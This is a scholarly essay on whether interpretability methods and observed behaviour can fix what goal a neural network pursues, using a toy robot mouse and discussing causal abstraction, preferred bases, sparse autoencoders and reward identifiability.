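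Every type of map stayed near 50% accuracy for one algorithm, which copies the first vector and works out the answer in a single step. A non-linear map could reach over 99% on its training data with 1,000 examples, but could not reach 55% with 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to fit the complicated function that their proof describes.

In another experiment, the researchers trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The networks received three pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did. The "And-Or-And" algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The "And-Or" algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then answers yes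 if both checks succeed.

| Algorithm the network learned | Match to that algorithm, linear map | Match to the rival, linear map | Match to the rival, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | about 100% | about 65% | 100% |

A linear map distinguished the two algorithms, but a non-linear one didn't. This result is the clearest evidence in the paper because the rival algorithm is known to be wrong.

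The language model experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model started to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps.

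The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. They scored well because a random network's activations still carry information about the sentence. A powerful map can compute the answer from that information, then select an activation from which the network happens to output the right name.

### What is left of "it pursues G"

Suppose researchers find that a network implements an algorithm for pursuing G, which stores a target, compares the available actions with it and picks the best match, and every intervention confirms this. If they allowed all alignment maps and the five assumptions hold, they have learned only that the network behaves as such an algorithm would. The same tests would confirm any other algorithm with that behaviour, including one with a different target. If someone built Block's lookup table as a network that met the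 assumptions, it too would implement the planner's algorithm.

Their claim is still well defined, because the alignment map can be adjusted to compensate for any rewriting, as Biehl and Virgo's interpretation map was. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that an abstraction carries over to a reparameterized model, but adds that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented. But the claim is too easy to satisfy, because it now depends only on behaviour, which is also why it stays true under every rewriting.

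The theorem does not allow every goal, because the network's outputs must agree with the algorithm's when nobody intervenes. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese doesn't implement an algorithm for avoiding it. But results from untrained language models show that a high score under interventions doesn't guarantee this agreement. An experimenter should therefore also report how well the network does the task without intervention, and how well the same kind of map does on a random network.

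### The rock and the prime tester

Philosophers had a version of this problem decades earlier. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states by fixed rules. By his argument, a rock implements a machine that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences such as gravity ensure that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice between 12:00 and 12:07. If "A" stands for all the states it passes through in the odd-numbered minutes and "B" for all those in the even-numbered ones, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA.

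Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a single matching history is not enough for implementation. A machine's rules also cover what it would do from states it never enters or under slightly different conditions. Putnam's construction does not ensure that the rock would have gone on to a "B" state if somebody had kicked it at 12:03.

Defenders of Putnam have since narrowed their claim. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues only that every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program run over a limited time. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses this version of the argument against the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. Whether or not it succeeds there, it is little threat to claims about goals. If we say that the mouse wants cheese, part of what we mean is what it would have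 done if the cheese had been on the other side, and a record of one run doesn't show that.

But Chalmers found that his own reply was weaker than it looked. A system with a reliable clock, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, has enough dependable states to implement every automaton that takes no input. For automata with inputs, he adds a memory that enters a different state for each possible history of inputs. Any system with a dial and such a memory implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. He imagines one machine that always outputs 0, and another that tests whether its input is prime but outputs 0 either way. With a dial and such a memory attached, the first machine implements the second machine's automaton.

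Chalmers concludes that an automaton with unstructured states is the wrong model of a mind. He proposes an automaton whose states have many components, and requires each component to correspond to a separate physical region that can vary independently. Very few systems have the right parts affecting each other in the right ways.

Causal abstraction appears to include all of this, since the interventions test what would have happened and every variable has its own slice. The theorem still holds because a slice of a translated activation may depend on every unit in the layer and isn't a physical region. The assumption that no two inputs share an activation also makes each layer very similar to the memory in Chalmers's argument. The interventions can also do some of the computing. In the mouse, setting the target width to m means setting c to mw, so an experimenter has to look at the wall before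 knowing what value to give the cheese unit.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which the intervention goes further and adds a new part to the circuit. The circuit receives two pairs of symbols. One part computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer, which is true if both pairs match or neither does. No part holds the comparison of the second pair, but one can recover it by checking whether the two parts agree. So a reversible relabelling turns the circuit into one that compares each pair separately. But to set "the first pair matches" to true in the relabelled circuit, an experimenter must replace the part that computes the final answer with a new part that compares the second pair.

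Requiring separate physical regions would restore Chalmers's reply, but it would rule out too much. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier search of a network trained on the four-vector task did not find the two-comparison algorithm in any group of units, but that rotating the activations revealed it. The requirement also assumes that the hardware's axes are special, and whether training makes them so is a separate question. Even a stricter theory might not give a single answer, because a system could still implement several automata at once. Shagrir raises this possibility against theories of implementation in general.

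### Keeping the maps simple

Most researchers already restrict the alignment map. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, describes the standard method, which is to search for a variable in a small linear subspace. The results for And-Or and And-Or-And show how much restricting the map can help. In the Pythia experiments, too, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did.

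We also have good reason to distrust a mapping that is as complicated as the computation it is supposed to reveal. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that by Putnam's reasoning a list of consecutive integers implements any program, with N standing for step N. Such a mapping only lists the program's steps.

Sutter and colleagues' maps behind false matches were quite learnable, except the one for the algorithm that copies the first vector. Geiger and colleagues say that reversible networks couldn't learn the maps the theorem requires, but this is true only of that exception. Allowing only linear maps, however, would miss some real representations. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector, though they know of no such case in a pretrained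 language model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, which is the dilemma in their title.

How simple a map is also depends on the coordinates one starts from. Suppose the mouse's hardware held (m, w), and the next layer undid the twist before applying the readout. The width algorithm would then need no translation, while the cheese algorithm would need the twisted map. A limit on complexity can therefore support a claim about one mechanism, but not about every network that behaves the same way. Even a restriction to linear maps leaves a choice of which linear maps to allow. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps are orthogonal matrices, so rotating a network's activations can't change the best score, but stretching them might. Researchers have to choose the starting coordinates, the family of maps, and the score at which a simple map is good enough.

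### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that memorises answers should fail on inputs outside its training data. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the Juana and Kristi task by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. On the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even complex maps now failed. On the fully trained one, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. Testing on new names thus removed a false match and kept a plausible one, without the need to assume that representations are linear.

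The result depends heavily on how different the new inputs are. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not, and the untrained models passed. The And-Or networks also matched the wrong algorithm on newly drawn vectors. Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't distinguish between two algorithms that both solve the task for all such data.

In the mouse example, a maze with no wall might distinguish the cheese algorithm from the width algorithm. If w is 0 in that maze, the output is 2c and the mouse still goes to the cheese. The cheese algorithm predicts this, while the width algorithm makes no prediction because neither passage is wider. That is a good reason to prefer the cheese algorithm, but it comes from the mouse's behaviour in a new situation, not its internals. Someone could also add a rule for equal passages to the width algorithm, and a perfect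 map to the amended algorithm could still exist, because the theorem covers every countable set of inputs. Generalisation tests only show whether a given training method finds a map that works beyond its data. The experimenter chooses the method, the amount of data and what counts as a new kind of input.

### Preferring natural properties

David Lewis thought some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really are alike. In his 1983 paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals", he argued that interpretations of a person should favour these natural properties. Suppose everything someone does fits two possible desires. One is for a long life. The other is for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case it is for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. On Lewis's view, we should prefer to attribute the first desire.

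This rule favours cheese over "a passage whose width matches a target that the cheese sets". Sensible people already seem to choose between such hypotheses this way, and unlike a limit on the map, the rule applies directly to the content of the goal. It doesn't help decide whether the mouse is seeking cheese or avoiding a trap it expects on the other side, since traps are as natural as cheese.

One could also apply the rule to the states inside the network, and accept an alignment map only if its slices are natural parts of the mechanism. Chalmers considers a similar objection to Putnam's rock, whose "A" state lumps together unrelated conditions. He doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states can exclude such cases, and notes that the line must be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. It is hard even to identify the candidates for natural states in a network,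 since single units, directions and curved surfaces have all had supporters. A network might also group situations in ways that seem unnatural to people but predict its behaviour very well. Lewis's rule doesn't settle which properties are natural, or how much naturalness should count against a better fit.

### Asking what the match explains

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and look for the missing constraint elsewhere. They say that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps are permitted. If every reversible map is permitted, the network implements every algorithm that solves its task. They regard this as a useful minimal notion of implementation, since the map gives an experimenter complete control over the variables. But a true claim of implementation may explain very little. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*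 (2026) notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself.

Geiger and colleagues say a good explanation should predict what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training. An algorithm helps with this only if the network handles new inputs through the same variables. They cite work in which variables found by linear maps predicted whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. If the variables exist only in a contrived translation, we have little reason to expect them to carry over to new inputs.

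This fits goal claims well, because people usually ascribe goals to predict what a system will do next. It also allows for mistakes. Suppose a mouse fails to reach the cheese in one odd maze. If we describe the mouse with an algorithm that matches its behaviour perfectly, the wrong turn is part of the plan and the mouse never fails. To say that it wanted the cheese and made a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that a state can misrepresent something only if we sometimes rank a less accurate description above a more accurate one.

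They don't offer a general rule for that ranking, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. Two researchers who want to predict different things could therefore choose different maps and ascribe different goals to the same network. Once the researchers state what they want to predict, others can check which goal predicts it better.

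## Do architecture and training single out preferred coordinates?

A network has a preferred basis if its architecture or training makes some axes special. Researchers would then have less freedom in choosing coordinates, and a claim like "Unit 1 encodes only the cheese" might deserve more weight than a claim about a mixture of units. The usual sources of a preferred basis are activation functions that act on each unit separately, optimizers that scale each weight's step separately, and the rounding of numbers in hardware.

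### Axes from the activation function

The only invertible matrices that pass through a ReLU are those that shuffle the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors. Godfrey and colleagues prove that these symmetries in turn determine the axes. These matrices are exactly the invertible ones that map the set of positive half-axes to itself, and any finite set of rays that all of them preserve must lie along the axes. A ReLU layer's axes are therefore more than a notational convention.

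Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether these axes are easier to interpret than others. They used network dissection, which measures how well a single unit's activity matches one of a fixed list of concepts. In a ResNet-50, an image classifier with ReLUs, fewer units matched a concept as they rotated the activations away from the original axes. In a version without the ReLU at the output of each block, rotation did not reduce the number of matches. This is good evidence that an activation function can align recognisable concepts with single units.

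Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, extended Godfrey and colleagues' test of whether a network can recover from a rotation. In an image classifier with 92% accuracy, they rotated one layer after another just before the activation function. Each time, they froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights.

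Part of this result follows from algebra, since a ReLU applied after a change of coordinates can permanently erase information, as it did in the mouse example. The experiment shows that the later layers can't work with arbitrary axes, but it doesn't show that the original axes were the only good ones, because the rotated layers weren't retrained.

If only one set of axes were good, networks trained from different random starting points should all find it. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two such networks so that their activities matched as closely as possible. The match was far from perfect, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved it. Two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, except among the narrowest networks.

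*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports, by contrast, that networks trained from different starting points matched better along their own axes than along randomly rotated ones, and that the match weakened gradually as the rotation grew. The two findings are compatible, since matching better than random axes is a much weaker requirement than matching neuron for neuron. Godfrey and colleagues found something similar when they connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Shuffling and rescaling the channels in between reduced accuracy by less than 10 points at all but one layer, but an arbitrary affine map barely reduced it at all.

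Brown and colleagues made networks agree much better by giving them the same first two blocks and freezing these before training the rest. This suggests that the later layers partly follow whatever axes the early layers happen to use. Similarly, drivers in one country all keep to the same side of the road, and which side it is matters a great deal to anyone driving there, but you can learn little from it about where they want to go.

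### Axes from the optimizer

In large transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Apart from small effects of normalization, the architecture should not make any coordinate stand out, because the residual stream has no activation function of its own. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates had absolute values above 6 at some point.

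To avoid relying on a cutoff, they measured kurtosis, which is higher when extreme values are more common. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation would look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The actual kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same activations.

Elhage and colleagues then ruled out possible causes. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. They rotated the weights of a finished model to see whether rounding errors favoured the original axes, but the loss barely changed from about 3.02. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3. The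 extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed when all the layers shared one rotation, but mostly disappeared when each read and write had its own.

This left Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this makes every weight move by about the same amount, so only the sign of each gradient matters. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Leaving out the minus sign, gradient descent moves them along (1, 0.1), while Adam moves them along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, the gradient becomes (0.78, −0.64) and Adam moves along (1, −1). That is the direction (1, 0) in the old coordinates, so rotating the axes changes the direction in which Adam moves the network.

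Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the residual stream's preferred basis to the Adam optimizer. Later evidence supports this explanation. When a language model with 12 million parameters was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, its residual stream had no preferred basis.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general test for optimizers. It applies to rotations of paired weight matrices, such as an attention head's queries and keys. Let G be the gradient for one of the matrices. An update rule that uses only the current gradient respects these rotations if and only if one can write the update as H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any function that turns one matrix into another. It is easy to check that such a rule passes. A rotation Q turns G into GQ, and since QQᵀ = I,

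H(GQQᵀGᵀ)GQ = H(GGᵀ)GQ

so the new update is the old one, rotated. Singh also proves that a rule which applies one fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient must fail. Adam's first step is a rule of this kind.

Singh tested this on pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The two networks in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had rotated queries and keys. Both received the same data in the same order. A control pair differed only by a tiny random change to the weights. After one step of Adam, the rotated pair's outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as the control pair's. By the end of training, the rotated pair's query-key products differed by 56% relative to their size. Rotation doesn't change this product, so the two networks had learned different attention patterns. Under gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close as the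 control pair.

So the choice of axes can affect which solution training finds, but it need not affect how good that solution is. In a similar test with LoRA fine-tuning on text, the two models diverged from the first update under Adam, but their final losses on new text differed by only about 0.0008.

### What changes with Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, writes M as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition) and moves the weights along UVᵀ, which is M with every nonzero singular value set to 1. Rotating M on either side rotates the update in the same way, so Muon favours no axes. In Singh's experiment, the rotated pair trained with Muon drifted apart late in training, but the control pair did too, by the same amount.

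If Adam is responsible for the extreme values in the residual stream, a model trained entirely with Muon shouldn't have them. But people rarely train language models that way. *MUON+* (2026), which experimented on GPT-style models, used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the embeddings, the final readout and the normalization layers. The embeddings write to the residual stream and the readout reads from it, so AdamW could still give the stream preferred axes. The hidden units inside the blocks also keep their activation functions, whichever optimizer trains them. Running the kurtosis test on a large model trained with this mix of optimizers would show how much of the preference remains.

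Muon also affects properties of a network that don't depend on the choice of axes. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that weight matrices trained with Muon have nearly equal singular values, while those trained with Adam have uneven ones. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) also reports differences in singular values, in both the weights and the intermediate representations, for networks that process 3D shapes and molecules. Rotations don't change singular values, so these differences are in the mechanisms, not the notation. Nearly equal singular values also make it harder to find natural axes, because a matrix with clearly different singular values has definite singular directions, but if the values are all equal, any set of perpendicular directions can serve as the singular directions.

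### Axes from rounding

Elhage and colleagues found that rounding hardly mattered at the precision people normally use for training. It matters much more when engineers compress a model, because a few extreme coordinates can ruin the precision of all the others. Suppose a single 4-bit scale, which has 16 levels, has to cover activation values from −20 to 20. The levels are about 2.7 apart, so a coordinate that stays between −1 and 1 keeps only its sign.

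The rotations in *QuaRot* solve this by spreading extreme values over many coordinates. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 then kept 99% of its zero-shot performance. The original axes affect how well a model performs after compression, but engineers treat them as a nuisance and use rotations to replace them.

### Computing coordinates from the network

Another approach is to work out good coordinates from what the network does, whatever axes it came with. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the Interaction Basis. For each layer, it uses two matrices, both averaged over a dataset:

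G = average of hhᵀ,  M = average of JᵀJ

Here h is the activation, and J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to h. G describes how the activations vary, and M describes which changes in h affect the output. The method first whitens the activations, which turns G into the identity matrix. It then rotates them to align with the eigenvectors of M, drops any direction that has no effect on the output, and scales the rest by their effect.

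The method gives the same basis whichever linear coordinates it starts from, except that some axes may be reversed. If M has repeated eigenvalues in the rescaled coordinates, however, the method does not determine which directions to use among those with the same eigenvalue. The basis also depends on the dataset.

For the robot mouse, with all four situations equally common, G is already the identity matrix. The slopes are (2, 1) everywhere, so M = [[4, 2], [2, 1]], which has eigenvalues 5 and 0. The direction with eigenvalue 0 drops out, leaving a single coordinate, 2c + w. The rewritten mouse, which holds (c + w, w), ends up with the same coordinate. But this coordinate is just the mouse's output, which mixes the cheese with the wall. It shows how strongly the mouse is inclined to turn right, but contains no separate record of where the cheese is.

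A real network has many outputs and many layers, so its Interaction Basis could be more informative. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. They compared it with principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which activations vary most. In a small transformer that does modular addition and a simple image classifier, the new basis better isolated the features that mattered for the computation. In GPT-2 small and a language model with a million parameters, the features were no easier to interpret and still interacted densely.

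One possible reason is that the method allows no more features than the layer has dimensions, while a language model may represent many more. So coordinates can be well defined and still be of little use for understanding a model, let alone for finding its goals.

### Retraining and resizing sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary, which can contain more directions than the activations have dimensions. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers try to interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it. Many hoped that these latents would be the features the model really uses. If so, training the autoencoder again should find the same ones.

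In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For autoencoders with about 33,000 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. When they compared nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given one appeared in none of the others. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so being interpretable doesn't show that a latent is one of the model's own parts.

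The autoencoders above keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. Older designs, which penalise total activity instead, gave more consistent results. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the dictionary size of sparse autoencoders. On GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in a larger dictionary had no close counterpart in one with 768. Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, so these latents carried information it had missed.

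Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The split was approximate, since the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variation in the directions. But a language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

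The mouse example shows why this happens. A dictionary of four latents could represent "cheese right", "cheese left", "wall left" and "wall right". Two would be active in every situation, with a total activity of 2. Another dictionary could have one latent for each of the four combinations, such as "cheese right and wall left". Only one would be active at a time, with an activity of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training that rewards sparsity selects the second, in which no latent stands for the cheese alone. A researcher could therefore point to a cheese feature only with the first dictionary, even though the mouse is the same in both cases.

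Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in the more recent *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, though most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The smaller dictionary may help explain why this figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's.

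Removing stable latents also damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents often responded to fragments of words, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents as a group occupied much the same part of activation space in each autoencoder. They infer that autoencoders often learn different axes within a shared region. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so knowing the region narrows the search for axes only a little.

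A latent that recurs across autoencoders is a better basis for a claim about a model than one that appears once. But all 96 autoencoders were trained on activations from the same model, and all measured error by Euclidean distance. Rotating the activations would only rotate the best dictionary, but stretching them along some directions could change which dictionary is best. Recurrence across these autoencoders therefore doesn't show that the latent would appear in an equivalent network, or in a second model trained from scratch.

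### From special axes to goals

Someone who trusts preferred coordinates can argue that these coordinates are facts about the machine. If an activation function acts separately on the cheese unit, later layers receive that unit's value as a distinct quantity, and a description that mixes it with the wall leaves out something about how the mouse works. The axes also help predict what further training would do. Under Adam, two networks with the same behaviour can learn different things from the same data, as Singh's rotated pairs show. If having a goal includes a disposition to adapt under training, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, the axes may be among the facts that make a claim about a network's goals true.

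This is a good argument for considering the axes when a claim is about one particular mechanism, but it doesn't show that we can tell from the axes what the mechanism is for. The mouse that seeks cheese and the one that runs from it differ only in their readouts. If Adam trained both, and the same activation function acts on each unit, both mice have the same preferred axes, so a list of those axes can't tell us which goal a mouse has.

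Elhage and colleagues removed the preferred axes from the residual stream by inserting rotations, and their models predicted text as well as before. If goals depended on those axes, the rotations would have changed or removed any goals the models had without affecting how well they predicted text. It is more plausible that the extreme values along those axes were a side effect of training, as Elhage and colleagues thought.

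Preferred axes can still be a good place to look for a goal, and researchers can test whether they are by repeating their search after a random rotation. If single units predict what a network will seek in new situations better than single coordinates do after the rotation, the original axes have helped to find something relevant to its goals. If the rotated coordinates predict this just as well, the original axes haven't helped the search, however important they were during training. Researchers have already used network dissection to make this comparison for visual concepts. The 11 cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found in their maze network would be a natural place to try it for goals, because a ReLU acts on each of those channels separately.

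## How far does behaviour fix a goal?

Watching a mouse for a minute seems enough to learn whether it seeks cheese or runs from it, which we can't learn from a list of preferred axes. Suppose a researcher knows a network's whole policy, including what it would do in mazes nobody will ever build. Rewriting the network's internals without changing its behaviour doesn't affect that knowledge. But many descriptions of a goal can fit one policy, just as many sets of weights can compute one function. Some of these descriptions differ only in notation, while others seem to describe very different minds.

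### Points for getting halfway

The mildest case is changing the units of an agent's utility function, which replaces U with aU + b for some positive a. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) regard this as unproblematic because the order of the agent's preferences stays the same.

Reinforcement learning needs more care, because the agent receives a reward at every step and maximizes the total. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. For example, the mouse could be in a corridor with three squares: the start, the middle and the cheese. Stepping onto the cheese earns 10 points and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. If every step earns 2 extra points, eating the cheese from the middle earns 12 points, but pacing up and down forever earns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, so the best policy is never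 to eat.

Other additions are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, start from a potential Φ, which is any function that gives a number to each state. If action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is 0 in any state that ends the run. The mouse earns γΦ when it enters a state and pays Φ when it leaves. The payment comes one step later, so it counts for γ times as much, and the two cancel. All that remains of the additions is −Φ for the starting state, which is the same whatever the mouse does.

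| Step | Original reward | New reward, with Φ = 5 in the middle and 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle to cheese | 10 | 5 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −5 |

Running straight to the cheese earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the new one. The new reward must deduct points when the mouse leaves the middle. If the mouse only got an extra 4.5 points whenever it arrived there, a straight run would earn 13.5 points and pacing forever would earn about 23.7. Abel and Ho make the same point about a runner training for the Boston marathon. She must dislike slipping back as well as enjoy beating yesterday's time, or her best plan is to slow down and improve over and over again.

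Ng and colleagues show that any change beyond these additions and positive rescaling may lead to worse policies, unless one assumes more about the environment. In a known environment, more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that the reward for an impossible step, such as walking through a wall, can be anything. One can also shift reward between the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same.

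So a researcher might describe the mouse as wanting only cheese, or as liking the middle of the corridor and hating to leave it. Both descriptions predict the same run. Watching the mouse learn may not settle the question either. Many learning agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from each action in each state. After every step, they adjust it in proportion to

R + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

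which is the gap between what they now expect and what they expected before. If we add Φ to every estimate, this gap grows by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly what Ng and colleagues add to the reward. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves on this basis that two learners make the same updates throughout if one receives the extra rewards and the other merely starts with estimates that are higher by Φ. For a broad class of ways of choosing actions, they also behave identically. One mouse gets points for reaching the middle. The other gets none, but began by expecting more from being there. A desire in one description has become an expectation in the other.

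### When the difference matters

It may not matter which description is right. Skalse and colleagues give a general condition. Let f(R) be what an observer would learn if the true reward were R, and let g(R) be what the observer wants to know. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

If f and g are both the mouse's best route through a maze, the condition holds trivially. But suppose a keeper wants to use the reward to decide which of two rooms to put the mouse in. The best route is worth 9 points from room A and 6 from room B. With a potential of 5 in A and 0 in B, these totals become 4 and 6, so a keeper who relied on the new reward would choose B. The keeper could not detect this problem from the mouse's own choices. If the mouse could walk into either room from a hall with potential 0, the new reward would include 4.5 points for entering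 A, and the mouse would choose A under both rewards.

Even the choice of units matters for some purposes. If the cheese is across a puddle and an engineer adds a penalty of 5 points for getting wet, the mouse will cross when its original goal gives 10 points for cheese, but stay home when it gives 1. Anyone who plans to combine goals therefore needs to know more than which choices each goal produces alone.

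Skalse and colleagues prove that if data leave a goal ambiguous, anything computed from those data leaves it at least as ambiguous. More revealing data can help, including records of an agent's mistakes. A mouse that always takes the best option shows only which option is best. If it makes more mistakes when the options are nearly equal, as MacDermott and colleagues' formula assumes, its success rate also shows how much better the best option is, but only to an observer who knows how reliable the mouse is.

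### A goal's form and its meaning

Abel and Ho describe these cases using the distinction in linguistics between form and meaning. A reward function is the form of a goal, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They suggest that in the usual framework of reinforcement learning, the meaning is a ranking of policies from better to worse. Adding a potential changes the form but keeps the meaning. Someone who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. That goal has much the same meaning but may be easier to plan for, because it is easier to think of one dish than of every restaurant to avoid.

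Some goals can't be written as a reward of a given form. Imagine a mouse that meets a red door and a blue door equally often, and whose goal is to turn the same way at both. Turning left at both or right at both is good, and mixing is bad. Suppose we try to express this goal by assigning points to each turn at each door. The two good policies together include each turn at each door once, and so do the two bad ones, so the two pairs have equal total scores. The good policies therefore can't both score higher than both bad ones. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of policies into good and bad that such rewards can't express. A researcher who assumes that every goal is a reward of this form would therefore misdescribe the mouse's goal, however closely they watched it.

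Behaviour doesn't even reveal the whole meaning of a goal, because that meaning is a ranking of all policies and the agent follows only one. If a mouse runs straight to the cheese, its behaviour doesn't show whether it prefers standing still to pacing. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour, because it ranks all policies equally. We can exclude this reward by requiring the agent's policy to score higher than the alternatives, but only if we assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

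### The mouse that hates cheese

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, a rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Here are four pairs that fit the policy of a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

| Reward | Planner |
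|---|---|
| +1 for cheese, −1 for no cheese | Takes the best action |
| −1 for cheese, +1 for no cheese | Takes the worst action |
| 0 for everything | Makes this mouse's usual turns, whatever the reward |
| 1 for making its usual turn, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the best immediate reward |

Every reward fits every policy, because one can always pair the reward with a planner that ignores it and produces that policy anyway. If we know that an agent acts optimally, watching it in many different environments can narrow down its reward. If we don't know how the agent plans, more observation doesn't help, because even the complete policy rules out no reward.

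The consequences could be severe for a machine that tries to help. For any policy and any reward R, the policy's shortfall from the best possible score under R, plus its shortfall under −R, equals the gap between the best and worst possible scores under R. At least one shortfall must therefore be half the gap or more. If the machine can't tell R from −R, it can't rule out a shortfall at least half as large as the worst policy's.

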